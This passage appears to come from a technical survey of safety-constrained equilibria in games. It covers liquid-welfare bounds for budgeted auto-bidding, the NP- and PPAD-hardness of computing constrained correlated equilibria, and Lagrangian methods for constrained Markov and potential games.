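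The proof compares what each advertiser wins at equilibrium with what it would get in the best allocation. An advertiser whose limits don't bind wins every ad it wants, so it loses nothing. An advertiser with a binding limit wins some of the ads it would get in the best allocation, and these count towards its liquid welfare at equilibrium. It loses the rest to other advertisers. For each lost ad, it bid at least the amount by which winning the ad would have raised its spending limit, and the winner paid at least that bid. The lost ads therefore contribute no more to the optimum than the total payments, which can't exceed liquid welfare at equilibrium. Adding the contributions of the won and lost ads shows that the optimum is at most twice the liquid welfare at equilibrium.

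An example in the paper shows that the factor of 2 can't be improved. Suppose there are two ads, and no advertiser may spend more than the total value of the ads it wins. With specific numbers, the values are:

| | First ad | Second ad |
|---|---|---|
| **Advertiser 1** | 0.11 | 0.9 |
| **Advertiser 2** | 1 | 0 |

Advertiser 1 gets the second ad for nothing because nobody else wants it, so it can spend up to 1.01 on the first ad, although that ad is worth only 0.11 to it. If advertiser 2 bids 1.005 for the first ad, advertiser 1 can outbid it and stay within its limit. Advertiser 2 can't win the ad back without paying more than 1, which is what the ad is worth to it. Total value is then 1.01, compared with 1.9 if each advertiser gets the ad it values most. With more extreme numbers, the ratio of the higher total to the lower one approaches 2.

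The best allocation is also an equilibrium if advertisers choose fixed bids and equilibrium only requires that no advertiser can gain by safely changing its bids. If advertiser 2 bids 2 for the first ad and advertiser 1 bids its true values, advertiser 1 would have to pay 2 to win the first ad, which exceeds its limit. Equilibria of the same auction can therefore lose almost half of the possible value or none of it. Allowing randomised deviations would rule out the better equilibrium, as in Chicken, because advertiser 1 could use its unspent allowance to win the first ad some of the time.

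#### How much budgets weaken the guarantee

Kroll and colleagues consider bidders who care about value minus payment. Earlier proofs for bidders without budgets show that some deviation would give a bidder a decent share of what it wins in the best allocation. A bidder with a budget may not be able to afford that deviation. Kroll and colleagues therefore let the bidder make it with some probability and otherwise stay out of the auction, choosing the probability so that the expected payment fits the budget. Staying out costs nothing and so leaves a margin equal to the whole budget, which makes this the same idea as mixing in a safe strategy under strict feasibility.

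The resulting bounds, next to those for bidders without budgets, are:

| Auction | Price of anarchy with budgets | Without budgets |
|---|---|---|
| First-price, several items | 2.188 | At most 1.58 |
| Second-price, several items | 2 | 2 |
| Uniform price, identical units | 2.188 | 2.188 |
| Generalized second-price, ad positions | 2.582 | 2.310 |

In a first-price auction, winners pay their own bids. In a uniform-price auction, all winners pay the same price per unit, set by the highest losing bid. In a generalized second-price auction, bidders compete for ranked positions on a page, and each pays according to the next bid below its own. Fikioris and Tardos attribute the figure of 1.58 to Syrgkanis and Tardos. The value of 2.188 for first-price auctions reproduces an earlier result by Colini-Baldeschi and colleagues. For all-pay auctions, in which losers also pay their bids, Kroll and colleagues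 find a price of anarchy of 3 when bidders have budgets.

Budgets weaken the guarantee for first-price auctions because of bidders who exhaust them. Such a bidder already contributes as much liquid welfare as it can, but its payments may also keep other bidders from winning. In the proof, its contribution therefore has to cover both its own part of the optimum and the part that other bidders lose to it.

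Allowing budgets could not have improved any of the bounds in the table, because each one covers the worst case over all possible budgets, including unlimited ones. The comparison therefore can't show whether a budget would help or hurt in a particular auction.

All the bounds except those for first-price and all-pay auctions also assume that bidders don't overbid, meaning that the most a bidder's bids could have made it pay for what it won doesn't exceed its liquid welfare on average. Without this assumption, the worst equilibrium can have very low welfare even when nobody has a budget. Suppose a second-price auction sells one item, worth 1 to the first bidder and 0.01 to the second. If the second bidder bids 1 and the first bids 0, the second wins and pays nothing. The first bidder could win only by paying 1, so it has nothing to gain by bidding more. Welfare is 0.01, compared with 1 in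 the best equilibrium, where both bid their true values.

#### Bidders who are still learning

Bidding software may never settle into an equilibrium, so some guarantees cover the whole learning period. In *Budget Pacing in Repeated Auctions*, Gaitonde, Li and colleagues (2022) analyse pacing, a common method in which the software bids the advertiser's value multiplied by a factor. It lowers the factor when it spends too fast and raises it when it spends too slowly. If all bidders use a gradient-based version of this method, liquid welfare over the whole period is at least half of the optimum, apart from an error that becomes negligible over many rounds. The result holds for first-price and second-price auctions and doesn't require the bids to converge. It assumes that values come from the same distribution in every round, although different bidders' values may be correlated within a round.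 Fikioris and Tardos report that an algorithm in *Autobidders with Budget and ROI Constraints* (2023) also achieves half of the optimum when bidders must meet a target return on their spending as well as a budget.

Gaitonde and colleagues also ran simulations based on data from Microsoft's Bing advertising platform. These showed that, as in the factory game, a method that serves each participant better can leave the group worse off. Adam, a popular alternative to their pacing method, brought individual bidders closer to their best fixed factor in hindsight than the pacing method did, but produced lower liquid welfare.

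Fikioris and Tardos drop the assumption that everyone uses a particular algorithm. In their model of repeated first-price auctions, values can follow any pattern, and each bidder only has to earn at least 1/γ of what they would have earned with the best fixed factor, where γ ≥ 1. The optimal liquid welfare is then at most γ + 1/2 + O(1/γ) times the actual liquid welfare, or about 2.41 times when γ = 1. They show that the ratio can be as large as the greater of γ and 2, so this bound is close to the best possible.

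Fikioris and Tardos give an algorithm that achieves γ = T/B for a bidder with budget B over T rounds, when no item is worth more than 1. If the budget is half the number of rounds, γ is 2. If it is a tenth, γ is 10, and the guarantee for liquid welfare is below a tenth of the optimum. Tighter budgets therefore weaken this guarantee, at least when values follow no regular pattern.

Gaitonde and colleagues proved that liquid welfare in second-price auctions can be an arbitrarily small part of the optimum even when every bidder does as well as its best fixed factor. Their guarantee of half the optimum for these auctions therefore depends on how the pacing method works, not just on each bidder's results. First-price auctions avoid this problem because a bidder who keeps others out with a high bid has to pay that bid.

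#### When bidders choose their own limits

In *Strategic Budget Selection in a Competitive Autobidding World* (Feng, Lucier and Slivkins, 2024), advertisers choose what budget to declare to the bidding software, so the constraints are part of their strategy. In a pure Nash equilibrium of these declarations, liquid welfare is at least half of the optimum, and this bound is tight. In a mixed equilibrium, the guarantee falls to a quarter.

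These guarantees depend on letting advertisers declare budgets. If they can state only a value per click or a target return, the optimum can exceed the liquid welfare at equilibrium by a factor proportional to the number of advertisers. With many advertisers, letting them declare budgets therefore makes the worst equilibrium much better, even though each chooses its budget in its own interest.

These guarantees all concern the worst equilibrium. To steer bidders towards the best one, a platform would first have to find it, and *Tight Inapproximability for Welfare-Maximizing Autobidding Equilibria* (2026) proves that even finding an equilibrium with close to the best welfare is computationally hard, with or without budgets.

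## How hard constrained equilibria are to compute

A mediator can recommend an equilibrium only if someone has computed it. Computer scientists consider a problem easy if some algorithm always solves it in polynomial time, meaning that the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size. Here the input is the table of payoffs and costs.

### A linear program and the step that fails

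Ordinary correlated equilibria are easy to find because they are the solutions of a linear program, a list of linear inequalities whose unknowns are the probabilities of the combinations of actions. There is one inequality for each ordered pair of a player's actions, which gives the four conditions for Chicken. The problem is still easy with a linear objective, such as maximizing the total payoff.

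*The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) points out that this works in the two-player games where Nash equilibria are intractable. In a Nash equilibrium the players randomise independently, so the probability of each combination of actions is the product of the players' separate probabilities. Those probabilities are unknowns, and a product of unknowns is not linear.

Requiring the agreed play to be safe causes no difficulty, because expected costs are linear in z. The difficulty comes from the deviations. For each deviation φ_i, a constrained equilibrium must satisfy one of two conditions:

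either some cost in c_i(φ_i ⋄ z) is above 0, or u_i(z) ≥ u_i(φ_i ⋄ z).

A deviation is ruled out if it is unsafe or unprofitable. Each of these conditions is linear, but the requirement that at least one of them hold is not. In the example with On and Off, "always A" was unsafe at one equilibrium and unprofitable at the other, but at their mixture it was both safe and profitable, so the mixture was not an equilibrium. With d deviations to rule out, there can be 2^d ways to choose which condition rules out each one.

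Checking a proposed equilibrium z is still easy. With z fixed, player i's best safe deviation can be found by solving a linear program in the entries of φ_i, and its payoff can then be compared with u_i(z).

### Finding the best equilibrium

Bernasconi and colleagues study the problem of finding a constrained ε-Phi-equilibrium whose value, measured by a linear function such as total payoff, is at least a fraction α of the best value of any exact constrained equilibrium. They prove that this problem is NP-hard for every constant α above 0 when ε = (α/s)², where s is the number of actions per player. An NP-hard problem has a polynomial-time algorithm only if P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt, so probably no fast algorithm can guarantee even 1 percent of the best total payoff at this precision.

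The proof turns a graph problem into a two-player game. The problem concerns independent sets, which are sets of vertices with no edges between them. For graphs with N vertices and a small number δ, it is NP-hard to tell those that have an independent set of at least N^(1−δ) vertices from those whose independent sets all have fewer than N^δ vertices.

In the game, player 2 names a vertex and a colour, red or blue. Player 2 earns 1 if player 1 plays Stay and nothing otherwise. Player 1's payoffs are much smaller. With g = α/8, they are:

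| Player 1's action | Player 1's payoff |
|---|---|
| Stay | 1.5g |
| Bet on red | 2g if the colour is red, g if it is blue |
| Bet on blue | 2g if the colour is blue, g if it is red |
| Probe v | Slightly over 2g if player 2 names a vertex other than v in blue, otherwise g |

Either player can also exit, which gives both players nothing and makes every cost slightly negative. The exit option exists only to make the game strictly feasible.

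The total payoff can be high only if player 1 often plays Stay. Player 2 must then name red and blue about equally often, or one of the bets would give player 1 a higher payoff than Stay. Probing a vertex v also gives player 1 a higher payoff than Stay unless player 2 names v in blue often enough, and the payoffs allow player 2 to do this for at most N − N^(1−δ) vertices at once. Probing any of the other vertices, of which there are at least N^(1−δ), is profitable, so in an equilibrium it must be unsafe.

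Both players share one cost for each vertex. When player 1 probes v, the cost for v is 1 if player 2 names v in red, −1 if player 2 names a neighbour of v in red, and 0 otherwise. The probe is therefore unsafe only if player 2 names v in red more often than all of v's neighbours together. This can't be true of two neighbouring vertices, because player 2 would have to name each in red more often than the other. The vertices with unsafe probes therefore form an independent set, which has at least N^(1−δ) vertices.

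Conversely, if the graph has an independent set of that size, the mediator can tell player 1 always to stay and tell player 2 to name, with equal probability, either a random member of the set in red or a random non-member in blue. Probing a non-member is then unprofitable, and probing a member is unsafe. Player 1 could make probing a member safe by sometimes exiting, but it would have to exit so often that it would lose more than it gained. This equilibrium has a total payoff above 1. If the graph has only small independent sets, no equilibrium has a total payoff above α/2.

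An algorithm that came within a factor α of the best total would therefore distinguish the two kinds of graph. The either/or condition makes the game hard, because finding a good equilibrium requires deciding for each vertex whether its probe should be unsafe or unprofitable.

### Trying prices on a grid

Putting a price on each cost removes the either/or, but the prices are then unknown as well, and a price multiplied by a cost that depends on z is not linear. If the prices are fixed, only z is unknown and the condition is linear again. The algorithm by Bernasconi and colleagues therefore tries many lists of prices:

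1. Choose a step τ, and list all combinations of prices that are whole multiples of τ and add up to at most 1/ρ, the bound that strict feasibility gives.
2. Take one price list for each player. Among the safe z that satisfy the priced incentive conditions with tolerance ε, find the one with the highest value. This is a linear program.
3. Repeat for every combination of price lists, and keep the best z.

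The linear program in step 2 can have an enormous number of inequalities, one for each corner of the set of deviations. A player who can react to recommendations has s^s deterministic deviations, because each of s recommendations can lead to any of s actions. The ellipsoid method avoids listing them. It encloses the possible solutions in an ellipsoid and tests the centre. If the centre violates an inequality, that inequality rules out about half of the ellipsoid, and the method encloses the rest in a smaller one. To look for a violated inequality, the algorithm only has to compute the deviation with the highest priced payoff at the centre. (For correlated equilibria there is also a simpler way. With one extra variable for each recommendation, about s² inequalities per player are enough.)

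Every z that passes the test in step 2 is a constrained ε-Phi-equilibrium, because at any prices the maximum priced payoff is at least the payoff of the best safe deviation. The best exact equilibrium also passes if τ = ε/m, where m is the number of costs a player has, each between −1 and 1. Rounding that equilibrium's prices down to the grid then changes the priced payoff of any deviation by at most mτ = ε, which the test allows. The algorithm's answer is therefore at least as good as the best exact equilibrium, although a player may still gain up to ε from a safe deviation.

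For a fixed number of costs, the running time is polynomial in the size of the game and in 1/ε. It can still be impractical. With two players, a margin ρ of 0.1 and a tolerance ε of 0.01, the numbers are:

| Costs per player | Price lists per player | Linear programs to solve |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,001 | About 1 million |
| 2 | About 2 million | About 4 trillion |
| 3 | About 4.5 billion | About 20 quintillion |

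This doesn't contradict the NP-hardness result, because the game built from a graph has a separate cost for every vertex.

#### Few actions, many costs

When there are many costs but few actions, random sampling can limit how many lists of multipliers we have to try. With m costs, the right list is a weighted average of m + 1 simple lists. One simple list is all zeros, and each of the others puts the whole 1/ρ on a single cost. Suppose we draw k simple lists at random, with those weights, and take their plain average. A player with s actions has only s² pairs of a recommendation and a response, so with k of about 8·log(s)/(ε²ρ²), there is a good chance that the average gives nearly the right penalty for every pair. At least one such average must therefore work, and there are at most (m + 1)^k of them to try.

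If ε, ρ and the number of actions are all constant, k is constant and the running time is polynomial. If the number of actions grows, the exponent grows with the logarithm of that number, and the running time is called quasi-polynomial. For an input of size 1,000, a typical quasi-polynomial time is 1,000^10 = 10^30 steps, which is far too many to carry out but far fewer than the 2^1,000 ≈ 10^301 steps of an exponential-time algorithm.

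Bernasconi and colleagues state this result for constant ε without mentioning ρ, but ρ must also be constant because 1/ρ² is in the exponent. They also infer that the NP-hardness result can't extend to constant ε unless the exponential-time hypothesis, that a standard NP-hard problem takes exponential time, is false. That inference also needs a constant ρ, but in the game built from a graph, ρ is 1/(4N²), which shrinks as N grows.

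All these results assume a fixed number of players. If n players have s strategies each, the payoff table has s^n entries, so with many players even reading the input takes too long. The algorithm must also try every combination of the players' price lists.

### Finding any equilibrium

A mediator might accept any equilibrium. In 2023, Bernasconi and colleagues left open whether an algorithm can always find one in time polynomial in the size of the game and 1/ε. They thought this problem was unlikely to be NP-hard, because under strict feasibility an equilibrium always exists and is easy to check. If such a problem were NP-hard, NP would equal coNP, which would be almost as surprising as P = NP.

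In their 2025 paper, Bernasconi and colleagues proved that the problem is PPAD-complete. PPAD is a class of search problems that always have a solution, for the same kind of reason that a fixed point always exists in Brouwer's theorem. The hardest problems in the class, called PPAD-complete, include finding a Nash equilibrium, for which nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm.

#### How copying removes the benefit of correlation

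A proof that constrained correlated equilibria are as hard to find as Nash equilibria has to stop the mediator's correlation from helping. It can't require independent play directly, because limits on expected cost are linear and independence is not a linear condition. Bernasconi and colleagues instead make one player copy the other, an idea they sketch for two players with the same list of actions.

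The game is zero-sum. Player 1 must play each action exactly as often as player 2 does, which is a linear constraint, and player 2 is unconstrained. Let h be the players' shared action frequencies, and let v be player 2's expected payoff under the agreed play. Let B(x, y) be player 2's expected payoff when player 1 uses the mixed strategy x and player 2 independently uses y.

Now consider coarse deviations. The only safe commitment for player 1 is h itself, since player 2's frequencies stay the same. Player 1 would then earn −B(h, h) instead of −v. For this not to be a gain, we need

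v ≤ B(h, h).

Player 2 may commit to any y, so we also need

v ≥ B(h, y) for every y.

Together these give

B(h, h) ≥ B(h, y) for every y.

The term v, the only one that depended on how the mediator correlates the actions, has dropped out. The remaining condition is that h is a best reply to itself. In other words, h is a symmetric Nash equilibrium of the game in which each player's payoff is determined the way player 2's is.

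Suppose, for example, that player 2's payoffs come from Chicken. The only strategy that is a best reply to itself is to be peaceful with probability 3/5, so both players must be peaceful that often. Player 2's payoff must then be exactly B(h, h) = 6. With two actions each, only one distribution has these frequencies and this payoff, and in it the players randomise independently. A mediator therefore can't correlate their actions, which in ordinary Chicken could raise both players' payoffs from 6 to 7.

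Any two-player game with positive payoffs can replace Chicken. Each player's actions then include those of both players in the original game, and B is chosen so that the two parts of h, once rescaled, are Nash equilibrium strategies for the two original players. A fast algorithm for constrained equilibria would therefore also find Nash equilibria quickly.

#### The full proof and the cases it covers

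The full proof is for the approximate solutions described earlier, which allow a slack ν on the costs. This slack also connects the result to the 2023 question, which assumed strict feasibility. When player 1 copies exactly, it has no margin, but if we count the slack as part of the threshold, it has a margin of ν.

The proof starts from polymatrix games, in which each player plays a separate two-player game against each of its neighbours in a network and uses the same strategy against all of them. Bernasconi and colleagues replace each player with a left copy and a right copy. Left copies play only against right copies, and each left copy must match its own right copy's action frequencies to within ν. The two teams' total payoffs sum to zero, as in the sketch. Adding up the incentive conditions gives the Nash condition of the original game, with an error that is small if ε and ν are small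 enough. Without the copying constraints, a linear program would solve these two-team games efficiently.

The hardness result covers two main cases:

| Number of players | Actions and costs per player | Precision at which the problem is hard |
|---|---|---|
| Two | Growing | Tolerance ε and slack ν shrink as a power of the size of the game |
| Growing | Constant | ε and ν shrink like 1 divided by the number of players |

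With many players, a full list of probabilities would be too long, so the algorithm must output a mixture of independent strategies. The paper leaves open whether the many-player case is still hard when ε and ν are constant.

Bernasconi and colleagues show that, if the exponential-time hypothesis for PPAD is true, finding a constrained equilibrium with k actions per player takes roughly k^(log k) time for a constant number of players and constant ε. They conclude that this lower bound essentially matches the quasi-polynomial running time of the price-grid algorithm. The match seems looser than that, because the lower bound is for games in which ν shrinks as a power of 1/k. If ν is the margin ρ, the 1/ρ² in the algorithm's exponent grows as a power of k, so the algorithm is no longer quasi-polynomial on those games.

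#### No harder than Nash

PPAD-completeness also means that finding a constrained equilibrium is no harder than finding a Nash equilibrium. To prove this half of the result, the authors look only for equilibria in independent play, which withstand every kind of safe deviation that Phi might contain. They write the search as a quasi-variational inequality, which asks for a point z in Q(z) such that

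F(z) · (z′ − z) ≥ 0 for every z′ in Q(z).

Here z lists the players' mixed strategies, and Q(z) contains the strategies that each player could safely use while the others keep to z. F(z) lists the players' marginal payoffs with the signs reversed, so the inequality means that no player can gain by a safe change. In an ordinary variational inequality, Q is fixed. The proof relies on a result that an approximate version of the problem is in PPAD even when Q depends on z. *Improved Hardness Results for Min-Max Optimization with Coupled Constraints* (2024) develops this approach for problems in which one variable is chosen to minimise a function, another is chosen to maximise it, and each restricts the values allowed for the other.

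### When a player's costs depend only on its own deviation

If each player's safe deviations do not depend on the agreed play, the linear program can exclude unsafe deviations from the start and include one inequality for each corner of the safe set. Bernasconi and colleagues show that the ellipsoid method then finds the best exact equilibrium in polynomial time, without Lagrange multipliers. In the same setting, a simple learning procedure finds an approximate equilibrium, as a later section explains.

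Bernasconi and colleagues' main instance, the marginally constrained coarse correlated equilibrium, combines coarse deviations with own-action costs. The factories fit this case when each has its own quota of one half. Factory 1's safe commitments range from never running dirty to running dirty half the time, so it is enough to check those two extremes. Committing to run dirty half the time would earn it 3.5 − 3·p2, while obeying earns 3 + p1 − 3·p2, so obeying is at least as good only if p1 is at least 1/2. The quota allows no more than 1/2, so p1 = 1/2. This method can't be used under the shared lake cap, because how often factory 1 may safely run dirty then depends on factory 2.

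Even with own-action costs, the set of equilibria may not be convex if players can react to their recommendations, as an earlier example showed. When it is not convex, no single linear program in z can describe it.

Most auctions with budgets don't fit this easy case, because a bidder's payment depends on the other bids, although Bernasconi and colleagues use such auctions to illustrate it. The 2025 paper uses budgets in repeated auctions as an example of costs that depend on everyone's actions. An all-pay auction does fit, because a bidder's payment depends only on its own bid.

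### Hardness without safety constraints

The linear program for ordinary correlated equilibria is small only if each player has few actions. In a game with several moves, a player's plan has to specify an action for every situation, so the number of plans can grow exponentially with the size of the game's description. The same happens in routing games, where a plan is a path through a network.

*The Complexity of Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games* (Anagnostides, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2026) studies polytope games, in which each player chooses a point from a region bounded by linear inequalities. Such a region can have exponentially many corners. The paper proves that finding an approximate correlated equilibrium of these games is PPAD-complete, even without safety constraints.

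The proof by Anagnostides and colleagues also makes one player copy the other, but through payoffs instead of costs. In its starting game, player 1 chooses a point x and loses the squared distance between x and player 2's point y. Player 2 loses the squared distance between y and f(x), where f is a given continuous function. In a Nash equilibrium x = y = f(x), so finding one means finding a fixed point of f, which is PPAD-hard in general. A correlated equilibrium gives only a set of points, each an average of values that f takes on the set. They show that finding even such a set is PPAD-hard if the number of points may grow only polynomially and the error must be small enough for that number.

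To extend the result to polytope games, the paper replaces the squared distances with linear inequalities on the players' choices. It proves hardness for these games when the errors are exponentially small. For errors that shrink only polynomially, the result depends on the PCP-for-PPAD conjecture. OpenAI has claimed a proof of the conjecture, but the paper does not rely on that proof because human experts have not yet checked it.

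The complexity of computing exact or highly precise correlated equilibria in extensive-form games, where players move in turn along a tree, is still unknown. The same group showed in earlier work that an algorithm can efficiently find ordinary correlated equilibria in Markov games with a fixed number of players and a fixed last step.

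## Safety constraints in games played over many steps

A factory that pollutes a lake this season may leave it in worse condition next season. The limit on its pollution may also cover several seasons, so that polluting less in one allows it to pollute more in another. Constrained Markov games describe such situations by adding costs and thresholds to a Markov game, in which players act step by step and the state changes in response.

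### Limits on the expected total cost

The game lasts H steps, and chance picks the first state. At each step t, the players see the state s and take a joint action a. Player i then receives a reward r_i,t(s, a) and incurs a cost c_i,t(s, a), and the next state is s′ with probability P_t(s′ | s, a). A policy gives the probabilities of the players' actions for every step and state. It is safe if, for every player i,

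E[c_i,1(s_1, a_1) + … + c_i,H(s_H, a_H)] ≤ B_i,

where B_i is the player's threshold. The games in the earlier sections are the case with one state and one step. Chen, Ma and Zhou (2022), in *Finding Correlated Equilibrium of Constrained Markov Game*, mention two applications, a radio network whose users have a limit on their average delay, and a jammer with a limit on its average power.

As an invented example, suppose the factory game lasts two seasons and factory 2 always runs clean. Factory 1 then earns 3 in a season when it runs clean and 4 in a season when it runs dirty. Running dirty for a season does 1 unit of damage to a healthy lake and leaves it weak. If the lake is already weak, it does 3 units. The lake starts healthy, and the expected total damage may not exceed 2.

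| Factory 1's plan | Extra earnings | Total damage |
|---|---|---|
| Always clean | 0 | 0 |
| Dirty in one season | 1 | 1 |
| Dirty in both seasons | 2 | 4 |

The best safe plan in the table earns 1 extra, but Factory 1 can earn 4/3 extra by running dirty in the first season and then, in the weak lake, running dirty with probability 1/3. Its expected damage is then 1 + 3/3 = 2. A player's best safe policy may therefore have to randomise, which is never necessary without a constraint.

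### One player's problem as a linear program

When the other players' policies are fixed and depend only on the step and the state, the remaining player faces a constrained Markov decision process, the one-player version of the game, with rewards, costs and transitions averaged over the others' actions. Payoffs are not linear in this player's policy, because its early actions change how often it reaches each later state. But Ni and colleagues write total rewards and costs as linear functions of visit frequencies, where the visit frequency d_t(s, a) is the probability that at step t the state is s and the player takes action a.

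The best safe policy therefore comes from a linear program:

maximise Σ d_t(s, a) · r_t(s, a)

subject to Σ d_t(s, a) · c_t(s, a) ≤ B,

where both sums run over all steps, states and actions. The frequencies must also be consistent with one another. In the first step they must match the probabilities of the starting states, and after that

Σ_a d_t+1(s′, a) = Σ_s,a d_t(s, a) · P_t(s′ | s, a),

so the player is in s′ exactly as often as its earlier actions bring it there. Dividing d_t(s, a) by the total frequency of s at step t gives the probability of a in the policy.

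In the lake example, let x be the frequency with which Factory 1 runs dirty in the first season. Let h be the frequency with which the lake is healthy in the second season and Factory 1 runs dirty in that season, and let w be the same for a weak lake. Factory 1 maximises x + h + w subject to x + h + 3w ≤ 2. The lake can be healthy in the second season only if the first was clean, so h ≤ 1 − x, and weak only if the first was dirty, so w ≤ x. The best total is 4/3.

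A price of 1/3 per unit of damage gives the same value but, as in the one-shot factory game, doesn't enforce the limit. At this price, running dirty in both seasons is as good for the factory as any other plan.

If a mediator makes recommendations, each player observes their recommendation before acting. Ni and colleagues prove that if no safe deviation based only on the step, the state and the current recommendation benefits a player, then no safe deviation based on the whole history of play does either. They also show that it is enough to consider lotteries in which the player draws one deterministic deviation at the start and keeps to it. So for a given policy, a linear program can still find each player's best safe deviation. Deterministic deviations without a lottery are not enough, as Chen and colleagues also proved. For example, if factory 1 runs dirty in one season, it can safely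 gain 1/3, but only by randomising.

### When an equilibrium exists

Strict feasibility also guarantees a constrained Nash equilibrium in Markov games. Here it means that, whatever policies the other players use, each player has a policy that keeps all its costs strictly below their thresholds. The guarantee follows from a theorem of Altman and Shwartz (2000), which also underlies the one-shot result. The theorem covers games with no last step, and Ni and colleagues expect its proof to carry over to games that have one.

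Visit frequencies are also useful here. When the other players' policies are fixed, a player's best safe visit frequencies solve a linear program, so they form a closed, bounded and convex set. *Nash equilibria for total expected reward absorbing Markov games* (2023) uses a fixed-point theorem for maps that assign a set to each point. A fixed point is a joint policy in which every player plays a best safe reply. The policies in this equilibrium don't depend on the past, but players can't gain even from safe deviations that do. For games with general state spaces, *On approximate and weak correlated equilibria in constrained discounted stochastic games* (Jaśkiewicz and Nowak, 2022) proves that approximate equilibria exist and obtains a weak form of correlated equilibrium as their limit.

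Strict feasibility is a demanding assumption. Ni and colleagues note that in traffic, it would mean that each vehicle could avoid collisions whatever the other vehicles did. They call the assumption necessary when players have separate constraints, and give an example of a two-player, one-shot game that violates it and has no equilibrium. Some games that violate it still have equilibria, such as the factories' game under a cap of 1. When all players share the same constraints, Ni and colleagues prove that an equilibrium exists under a much weaker condition.

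### Adjusting prices until the limits hold

Chen and colleagues look for correlated equilibria by alternating between play and prices. Their algorithm starts with all prices at zero and repeats two steps for T rounds:

1. Subtract the priced costs from each player's rewards, and find an approximate correlated equilibrium of the resulting game, which has no constraints.
2. Raise a player's price if the play exceeds that player's threshold, and lower it if there is room to spare. Keep all prices between zero and a fixed maximum.

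The algorithm then picks one of the T rounds at random and returns the policy from that round. Any method for ordinary correlated equilibria can carry out the first step. The maximum multiplier is inversely proportional to the margin of strict feasibility, like the bound of 1/ρ in one-shot games. In *The Lagrangian Method For Solving Constrained Markov Games* (Das, Paternain and Chamon, 2025), the players also solve a game at the current multipliers, called a Lagrangian game.

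Assuming strict feasibility and bounded rewards, Chen and colleagues bound a player's expected gain from its best safe deviation from the returned policy, and the expected amount by which that policy's costs exceed their thresholds. Both bounds shrink in proportion to 1/√T, apart from the error in the first step. If that step uses a learning method called V-learning, reaching accuracy ε takes on the order of H⁹SA²/ε⁴ samples, ignoring logarithms, where S is the number of states and A is the largest number of actions any player has. Without constraints, V-learning needs about H⁵SA²/ε² samples, so halving ε requires four times as many samples rather than sixteen.

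#### Why an average can mislead

The returned policy may satisfy the incentive condition only on average. The lake example shows how, since the algorithm also covers games with one player. If the price of damage is below 1/3, factory 1 prefers to run dirty in both seasons. If the price is a little above 1/3, it prefers to run dirty in one. The price soon hovers around 1/3, and the factory runs dirty twice in about one round out of three, which keeps the average damage at 2. The algorithm then returns one of these policies:

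| Returned policy | Probability | Damage above the limit | Best safe earnings minus current earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dirty in both seasons | 1/3 | 2 | −2/3 |
| Dirty in one season | 2/3 | None | 1/3 |

The last column averages to zero, but neither policy is an equilibrium. One is unsafe, and under the other the factory could gain 1/3 by deviating safely. The negative entry is possible because an unsafe policy can earn more than any safe one.

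The example also contradicts the bound on violations as Chen and colleagues state it. Their measure counts only the damage above the limit, which averages 2/3 here however many rounds the algorithm runs. The average excess does shrink if unused room in some rounds offsets excess in others. If both bounds held as stated, the method would find approximate constrained equilibria in polynomial time, but this problem is PPAD-complete, as explained in the previous section.

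With one player, averaging the policies solves the problem. A factory that runs dirty twice with probability 1/3 and once with probability 2/3 earns 4/3 extra and just meets the limit. With several players, the average can fail too. Bernasconi and colleagues show this with the On and Off game, where a mixture of two constrained equilibria is unstable. If an algorithm returns each equilibrium with probability 1/2, the incentive condition holds in every draw, and therefore on average. But under the averaged strategy, player 2 can gain 1/3 by deviating safely.

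Announcing the drawn policy and applying the limit to it alone would solve the problem in the On and Off game, but not in the lake example, because neither policy returned in that case is an equilibrium on its own. The guarantee of Chen and colleagues therefore seems best read as applying to average costs and incentives over many rounds, not to any individual policy that the algorithm returns.

### Potential games and the failure of a single price

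In a potential game, one function Φ tracks every player's incentives. If player i changes its policy from π_i to π_i′ while the others keep theirs, then

V_i(π_i′, π_−i) − V_i(π_i, π_−i) = Φ(π_i′, π_−i) − Φ(π_i, π_−i),

where V_i is the player's expected total reward and π_−i lists the others' policies. The one-shot factory game is a potential game with Φ = p1 + p2, because a factory gains exactly as much as it raises its own probability of running dirty. A high potential need not mean high welfare. In this game the potential is highest when both factories run dirty, which gives them the lowest total payoff.

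*Provably Learning Nash Policies in Constrained Markov Potential Games* (Alatur, He and colleagues, 2023) adds shared constraints to Markov potential games. It proves that a safe joint policy with the highest potential is a constrained Nash equilibrium, because any safe deviation that benefited a player would raise the potential further. Under the lake cap of 1, the safe pairs with the highest potential are those with p1 + p2 = 1, which is the whole line of equilibria. In general, though, a constrained Nash equilibrium need not have the highest potential. In the switching game, where Φ = q1 + q2 + q1·q2, the traps are equilibria with a lower potential than the safe point at which both players use the new standard.

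One way to handle the safety constraint is to replace it with a penalty λ per unit of the shared cost. The penalized game is still a potential game, so fast algorithms exist for it. For a single agent, this is justified because the best value under the right penalty equals the best safe value. Alatur and colleagues show with a one-step game that this equality, called strong duality, can fail when several players choose independently.

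Two players receive the same reward, and each chooses between two actions, here called Low and High. The shared cost is 1 if both choose High and 0 otherwise, and its expected value may not exceed 1/2.

| | Player 2 low | Player 2 high |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 low** | 3 | 2 |
| **Player 1 high** | 2 | 4, with cost 1 |

If the players choose High independently with probabilities p and q, their expected reward is 3 − p − q + 3pq, and safety requires pq ≤ 1/2. The best safe choice is p = q = √(1/2), or about 0.71, which gives a reward of about 3.09.

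Suppose the reward now falls by λ for each unit of cost above 1/2 and rises by λ for each unit below it. If both players choose Low, the adjusted reward is 3 + λ/2, and if both choose High, it is 4 − λ/2. The highest adjusted reward is always one of these two, and it is smallest at λ = 1, where both equal 3.5. Independent players can safely earn only 3.09.

A mediator could achieve 3.5 by tossing a coin and recommending Low to both players or High to both. A single agent controlling both actions could do the same, which is why strong duality holds for one agent. If the players toss separate coins, they mismatch half the time and average only 2.75. Optimizing the Lagrange multiplier gives the value of coordinated play, but independent players cannot coordinate this way.

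This is consistent with the earlier result that a price can represent one player's best safe deviation. At the policy that earns 3.09, a price of about 1.59 makes each player indifferent between its two actions if the other keeps its strategy. But at that price the players would do better if both chose Low, so an algorithm that maximises the priced potential would never settle on this policy.

Lagrangian methods can produce an unsafe result. At the optimal multiplier of 1, both players choosing Low and both choosing High are equally good solutions, but both choosing High reaches twice the safety limit. Alatur and colleagues note that earlier experiments with such methods in cooperative games gave good results, but without guarantees.

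#### A conflicting claim

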